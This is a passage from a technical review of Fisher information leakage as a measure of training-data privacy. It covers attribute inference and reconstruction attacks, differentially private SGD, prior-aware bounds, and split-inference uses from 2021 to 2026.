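The researchers also tested whether η predicts the success of attacks on a hidden field. For IWPC, the field is the patient's VKORC1 gene variant, which has three possible values. For Adult, it is whether the person is married. Both attacks target a linear regression model, even though the Adult task is classification.

The experiments used two kinds of attacker. The white-box attacker knows the entire training set except the field being inferred, how the curator trained the model, and the noisy parameters. It works out which model each possible value would have produced and chooses the value whose model is closest to the released one. The black-box attacker knows the rest of the person's record, including the label, but can only query the model. It favors values that are common and that bring the model's prediction close to the known label. This second method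 comes from a 2014 study of warfarin dosing by Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues. For comparison, a baseline attacker always guesses the most common value.

On IWPC, the researchers varied the noise and the penalty on large parameters, with 100 random draws of noise for each setting. Both attacks became less accurate as η fell. White-box accuracy followed the mean η fairly closely whatever the penalty, while black-box accuracy tended to follow the model's prediction error. The paper concludes that a mean η of about 0.001 protects against both attacks with little increase in error. It plots the accuracies without listing their values.

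A mean η of 0.001 is very strict for the white-box attack. Suppose a field has two equally likely values one unit apart, and the model shifts in proportion to the field. The best possible white-box guess is then right about 69% of the time at an η of 1, 52% at 0.1, and 50.02% at 0.001. The white-box attack should do little better than chance well before η falls to 0.001, so probably only the black-box attack needed the stricter level.

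FIL is a poor guide to the black-box attack, because that attack may not depend on the person's own record. A working dosing model captures the link between the gene and the dose, and an attacker can apply this link to anyone whose dose is known. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared attribute inference attacks with imputation, which fills in a missing field from general patterns in similar data without using the model. They found that earlier attacks, including Fredrikson's, revealed no more than imputation, and that the risk was the same for people inside and outside the training set.

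In one test on the Texas-100X dataset, each method picked the 100 people it ranked as most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 other records to learn from, imputation was right for 62% of its picks and the best black-box attack for 60%. With only 50 records, the figures were 24% and 33%. The model helped the attacker who knew little about the population, mainly by revealing the population's general patterns. Differentially private training did not remove this risk.

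The 2021 paper compares its attackers only with a baseline that guesses the most common value, so its black-box results don't show whether the attackers learned the hidden field from the model or inferred it from the other fields. The released code includes an attacker that predicts the hidden field from all the other fields without using the released model, but the paper does not report that attacker's results.

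The white-box test is closer to what FIL measures, but it does not test the bound. The theory concerns unbiased estimates of continuous values, whereas these attackers choose between two or three categories. A guess that has to be 0 or 1 is unbiased only if it is always right. The results therefore support using η to rank risks, but they provide little evidence about whether $1/\eta$ is the right lower bound on an attacker's error. The white-box attacker in the released code also ignores how common each value is, so under heavy noise it can do worse than the baseline, which a more sensible attacker would never do.

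The last experiment combined the white-box attack with IRFIL. The researchers set σ to 0.001, computed η for the hidden field alone, and sorted the training records into ten equal groups by their initial η. On both IWPC and Adult, the attack was at first much more accurate in the group with the highest η than in the group with the lowest. Two rounds of IRFIL removed much of the difference, and after ten rounds accuracy was nearly constant across the groups. The released script also ran the attack at other noise levels, from 0.0001 to 0.01 on IWPC and up to 1 on Adult, but the paper shows results only for 0.001.

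The initial gap between the groups is good evidence that η identifies vulnerable people. The later levelling is weaker evidence that IRFIL leaves the groups equally exposed, because the attack, like the formula, treats the weights as fixed. The code gives the attacker the final IRFIL weights and doesn't change them as it tries each possible value of the hidden field, so the attack never uses the extra information in how the weights respond to that field. An attacker who reran all of IRFIL for each possible value could use that information, and might find that some groups are still more exposed than others.

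A similar problem affects the advice to choose σ so that the mean η is about 0.001. An average does not limit any one person's η, and a σ chosen this way depends on the data, although the formula treats it as fixed. The IWPC model has 14 parameters and about 3,855 training records. If changing one patient's field by one unit changed σ by one part in 3,855, the noise level alone would contribute an η of about 0.0014, above the target. The paper's attack tests avoid this dependence by using a preset list of noise levels, but a curator who followed the advice on real data would have to account for it.

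## Reception, extensions and criticism from 2021 to 2026

The 2021 paper won the best paper award at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, according to Guo's website and a footnote in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information (Extended Abstract)*. The extended abstract appeared in 2022 in a track for the best papers from other conferences. Later work extended the measure to neural networks and then examined its weakest assumption, that attackers are unbiased.

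### Extending the measure to neural networks

Because the 2021 calculation does not suit neural networks, Guo and colleagues instead measured what each step of private SGD reveals. In each step, the curator draws a random batch, computes a gradient for every example in it, and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit $C$. The curator then adds the gradients together with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ and updates the parameters. The Fisher matrix of step $t$ for one example $z$ has the same form as for output perturbation:

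$$\mathcal{I}_t(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 C^2}\, G_t^\top G_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the Jacobian of the clipped gradient with respect to the example's data. (The paper leaves out $C$, which is correct only if $C = 1$.) If the example is not in the batch, its matrix for that step is zero.

The Fisher matrix of the final model is at most the sum of these matrices, averaged over the randomness of training. A single training run gives an unbiased estimate of that average, and averaging over more runs makes the estimate more precise. The sum measures leakage to an attacker who watched every step, so it can overstate the leakage if the curator releases only the final model.

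Random batches help further, because the attacker does not know which steps used the example. If each step is also $\varepsilon$-differentially private and uses a fraction $q$ of the data, the curator can multiply the sum by

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)e^{-\varepsilon}}.$$

With 1% of the data in each batch and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, this factor is 0.027. Gaussian noise has a small probability of failing to meet the condition. Guo and colleagues kept that probability, over the whole run, below one divided by the number of training examples.

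The derivatives in $G_t$ exist only if every operation is smooth. The researchers therefore replaced ReLU, a common activation function with a kink at zero, with the smooth function tanh, and they smoothed the clipping rule as well. $G_t$ also has a row for every model parameter and a column for every data value, which can be too much to store. They avoided storing it by using diagonal FIL (dFIL), the trace of the Fisher matrix divided by the number of data values $d$. For an unbiased attacker,

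$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I})} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{dFIL}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

Computing the trace requires one directional derivative per data value, and the researchers estimated it from 50 randomly chosen values at each step. Even so, second derivatives take much more computing and memory than ordinary privacy accounting, and the researchers describe this as an obstacle to using the method on larger models.

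For comparison, Guo and colleagues derived a similar floor from Rényi differential privacy (RDP). An RDP guarantee of order 2 with parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the chi-squared divergence between models trained on any two values of a record to $e^\varepsilon - 1$. They combined this with the Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins bound, a relative of the Cramér-Rao bound that compares two separate values instead of making a small change to one. If every data value has a range of $R$, the result for an unbiased attacker is

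$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat z - z\|^2 \ge \frac{R^2}{4(e^\varepsilon - 1)}.$$

The 4 is there because every possible value has another at least $R/2$ away. For an age between 0 and 100, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 gives a minimum standard deviation of nearly 20 years. A guarantee can therefore be useful against reconstruction even when it is too weak to hide membership.

In the noisy average, the order-2 $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the RDP floor is 24.9, about a quarter of the Fisher information floor of 100. As the range of possible values widens with the noise held fixed, the RDP floor falls towards zero while the Fisher floor stays the same.

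### Reconstruction tests

The first experiment used logistic regression to separate handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, this time on all 784 pixels. With output perturbation at $\sigma = 0.01$, the model was 99.95% accurate and had a stated RDP $\varepsilon$ of 1.58. The paper gives the RDP floor as about 0.1, although its formula yields 0.065. The stated $\varepsilon$ also looks too low, because the paper makes it proportional to $1/\sigma$ here but to $1/\sigma^2$ in its example of Gaussian noise. Squaring it gives 2.49, which lowers the floor to about 0.02. All of these floors are much lower than those from dFIL, which were above 1 for every image.

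Guo and colleagues treat an error of 1 as "perfect privacy", since any guess between 0 and 1 for each pixel has an error of at most 1. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, object that an attacker who ignores the model and guesses mid-grey for every pixel has an error of at most 0.25. The floor on error does not apply to this guess, just as it does not apply to guessing 0.5 in the noisy average.

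The second experiment is better evidence for the measure. It used a reconstruction attack that Borja Balle, Giovanni Cherubin and Jamie Hayes published in 2022, in which the attacker knew the image's label and every other training record. The researchers cut the noise to $\sigma = 0.00001$ so that some attacks would succeed, then repeated the process 10,000 times and averaged the error for each image. The attack recovered the eight images with the highest dFIL and failed on the eight with the lowest. Across the dataset, the error followed the predicted lower bound, most closely for the most exposed images. Unlike in the 2021 attribute inference tests, the attacker estimated continuous values, as the theory assumes.

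Some images had reconstruction errors below their lower bounds, which would be impossible if the attack were unbiased. Guo and colleagues suggest that the attack becomes heavily biased when an image is hard to reconstruct. They found that the bound was still informative for all images where it was 1 or less.

They also trained convolutional networks with private SGD on all ten MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, over a grid of settings. On MNIST, accuracy could reach about 95% before the RDP floor fell below 1, and 97% before the dFIL floor of the most exposed image did. On CIFAR-10, both floors fell below 1 at about 55% accuracy, but the dFIL floor fell more slowly and was still at least 0.1 at 64%. These results also assume an unbiased attacker, so they show that Fisher accounting is less pessimistic than RDP accounting, but not how well an attacker with prior knowledge would do.

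### Attackers with prior knowledge

Real attackers usually know something about the data before they see the model. They know that neighboring pixels tend to be similar, for example, and they may have many similar images. Hannun and colleagues had acknowledged that the unbiasedness assumption might fail in such cases. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, replaced it with an assumption about the distribution of the data, using a result called the van Trees inequality. For any attacker, biased or not, the error averaged over that distribution is at least

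$$\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{dFIL}] + \mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{J})/d}.$$

Here $\mathcal{J}$ is the Fisher information of the data distribution. It is large when the distribution is concentrated, in which case the attacker can guess well without seeing any release.

In the noisy average, suppose the attacker's prior for the missing number is normal with variance 1/12, the same as that of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. (A uniform prior would violate the inequality's smoothness conditions.) The prior information is 12 and the dFIL is 0.01, so the floor drops from 100 to 1/12.01, or about 0.0833. This is almost exactly the prior variance, so the release barely helps the attacker. With noise of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the dFIL is 100 and the floor is 1/112, or about 0.0089. This is close to the unbiased floor of 0.01 because the prior now matters much less.

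The new bound no longer provides a per-example guarantee. It has to be an average because, for any record, an attacker who always guesses that record would always be right. Maeng and colleagues suggest also calculating dFIL for each input to catch unusually leaky ones, but the bound does not cover those inputs individually.

The researchers tested the new bound on instance encoding, in which a user sends a server transformed data instead of raw data. The mathematics is the same, with the encoding in place of the trained model. On synthetic data with a known normal distribution, an attack that used the prior had an error below the floor for unbiased attacks, but not below the new bound. The bound also held on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the images and estimated the prior from them.

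When Maeng and colleagues reduced that noise to 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an attack did better than the bound allows. They suspect that their method for estimating the prior failed because natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible images. If the estimate understates what an attacker knows, the bound is wrong, and they advise treating it as a guideline in such cases. This is a serious limitation for photographs or text, because nobody knows their exact distributions.

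Guo co-wrote two further papers in 2024. *Privacy Amplification for the Gaussian Mechanism via Bounded Support*, by Shengyuan Hu and colleagues, deals with Gaussian noise confined to a bounded range. *Guarantees of Confidentiality via Hammersley-Chapman-Robbins Bounds*, by Kamalika Chaudhuri and colleagues, again uses the inequality behind the RDP floor. Bourne and Allison group the second paper's practical bounds with those that cover only unbiased attackers.

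### Using the whole Fisher matrix

dFIL reduces the Fisher matrix to one average, which can hide large differences between directions in the data. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, keep the whole matrix:

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x - x\|^2 \ge \frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big( \big(\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{I}] + \mathcal{J}\big)^{-1} \Big).$$

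The 2023 bound adds up the information in all directions and then inverts the total. The 2026 bound inverts first, so a direction that leaks almost nothing keeps its high error even if another direction leaks badly. The two bounds agree when all directions leak equally, and otherwise the new one is higher. The difference is easy to see with two directions:

| Eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix | Prior information in each direction | 2023 floor | 2026 floor |
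|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.01 | None | 1.98 | 50.5 |
| 1 and 0.01 | 12 | 0.0800 | 0.0801 |
| 10,000 and 0.01 | 12 | 0.0002 | 0.042 |

Without a prior, the floor rises about 25-fold. A prior with variance 1/12 removes nearly all of that improvement, because the attacker can already guess both values more accurately from the prior than from the release. The improvement returns in the last row, where the release reveals one value almost exactly and little about the other.

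Hwang and colleagues also derived a lower bound for encoders that add no noise, for which the 2023 bound is zero. The new bound counts only the directions that the encoder discards for every input. For example, if an encoder drops one of two independent values, each with a normal prior of variance 1/12, the average error is at least 1/24 even if the server receives the other value exactly. If the encoder discards different directions for different inputs, there may be no direction that it always discards, in which case the new bound is also zero.

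The researchers tested the bounds on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, using publicly available diffusion models to estimate the priors for the images. No attack beat the bounds. On synthetic data with linear encoders, the best possible attack matched the mean-squared-error bound exactly, but the bound was often loose for deep, trained encoders. A version for LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look, also held but was looser still. The noise-free results need the support of these tests because they depend partly on a shortcut, which treats directions with very small eigenvalues as completely lost.

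The absolute error can be hard to interpret, since an attacker can get a low error on MNIST by drawing any plausible white squiggle on black. Hwang and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithm of the ratio between the floor with no release and the floor with the release. A value of zero means the release has not lowered the floor. The value is 0.0008 for the noisy average, and 2.2 if the noise is only 0.001.

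### An information-theoretic alternative

Bourne and Allison dispense with Fisher information. They measure the mutual information $\gamma$ between a record and everything visible during training, given all the other records. This is the number of bits that training reveals about the record. They combine it with the entropy $h$ of the data distribution, a measure in bits of how unpredictable a record is beforehand. Leaving aside a correction for the fact that stored data values are discrete, their bound for $m$ values is

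$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat x - x\|^2 \ge \frac{m}{2\pi e}\, 2^{2(h-\gamma)/m}.$$

For the noisy average with the normal prior, $\gamma$ is about 0.0006 bits and the floor is 0.0833, the same as the van Trees bound gives. Unlike the van Trees bound, this one also works for a uniform prior between 0 and 1, where it gives 0.0585. That is lower than the 0.0833 an attacker gets by always guessing 0.5, so some precision is lost.

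For private SGD, the curator can compute an upper bound on $\gamma$ before training, using only the batch sampling rates and noise levels. The bound needs no second derivatives and doesn't depend on network size. Bourne and Allison also add a margin for sampling error to their entropy estimate, which gives a bound with a stated confidence level. They contrast this with the 2023 method, whose estimate of the prior can err in the unsafe direction.

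They report the floor as a fraction of the root-mean-square error of the best guess made without the model. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the floor was 0.51 at an $\varepsilon$ of 16, so no attacker could on average cut the error of that guess by more than about half. The trained model was 96.1% accurate at this setting, one percentage point below a model trained without privacy. At an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the floor was between 0.68 and 0.75 across four image datasets. The error of a strong attack on a simple model stayed above the bound on average, although it fell below the bound for some individual images.

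Like the van Trees bound, this bound covers every attacker but averages over the population, so a curator cannot use it to find the most exposed people. It is better than FIL for judging how much reconstruction a training procedure allows in general, but the tests from 2022 still support using dFIL to rank individual records.

### Repeated releases

In *Reconstruction Limits for Repeated Differentially Private Aggregates*, Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2026) returned to the Cramér-Rao bound for a problem closer to the noisy average. In their setting, an organization publishes many statistics about the same people under a fixed total privacy budget, so each extra release means adding more noise to all of them. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the extra releases help an attacker who wants one person's value and may not know the other people's values.

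If the releases are copies of the same statistic, the attacker can do no better than average them. Under basic composition, which divides $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ equally among the releases, the extra noise outweighs the benefit of averaging. With a total $\delta$ of 0.00001, going from one release to ten raises the attacker's minimum variance about twelvefold. Under Rényi-style accounting, the two effects cancel, so the minimum variance stays about the same. In the earlier example, four copies of the noisy average halved the minimum standard deviation because the curator kept the noise fixed and let the total privacy loss grow.

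Releases that differ can reveal more. For example, comparing an average that includes the target with one that leaves the target out isolates that person's contribution. If every release covers the same people and the statistics treat them all alike, an attacker may recover the list of values but cannot tell which value belongs to whom. Zhang and colleagues present their figures as benchmarks for estimators that are unbiased near the true value, not as limits on every attacker.

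### Use in other work

Other researchers have used dFIL for split inference, in which a phone runs the first layers of a neural network and sends the intermediate result to a server that runs the rest. *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) proposed this use and reported that dFIL also indicated how hard reconstruction was for biased attackers with strong priors. Maeng and colleagues then measured how much accuracy was lost when they added enough noise to bring dFIL to 0.1, which means an unbiased attacker's reconstruction error is at least 10. They also tried changing the network and its training to recover some of that accuracy.

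| Model and task | Accuracy without noise | Layers on the phone | Accuracy with noise only | Accuracy with noise and the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 92.7% | Few | 10.7% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 92.7% | Many | 78.5% | 92.4% |
| DistilBert, sentiment of short texts | 91.0% | Few | 50.8% | 82.8% |
| DistilBert, sentiment of short texts | 91.0% | Many | 90.3% | 83.0% |

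When the phone ran few layers, noise alone reduced both models' accuracy to roughly chance. The changes usually improved accuracy, but they lowered DistilBert's when the phone ran many layers.

By 2025, researchers were comparing newer defenses with dFIL. *InfoDecom* (2025) uses the method as a baseline, setting the noise to reach a chosen dFIL. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) converts Fisher information into an estimate of the Shannon information available to the strongest attacker.

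None of these papers applies FIL to a large language model or reports its use in a deployed product. The closest case uses dFIL on DistilBert, a small language model, to measure what leaks about a user's input rather than about the training data. Second derivatives take a lot of computation, and text poses another problem because words are discrete while Fisher information depends on small, continuous changes. Maeng and colleagues worked around the second problem by having their attacker estimate the list of numbers that represents each word inside the model and then look up the nearest word.
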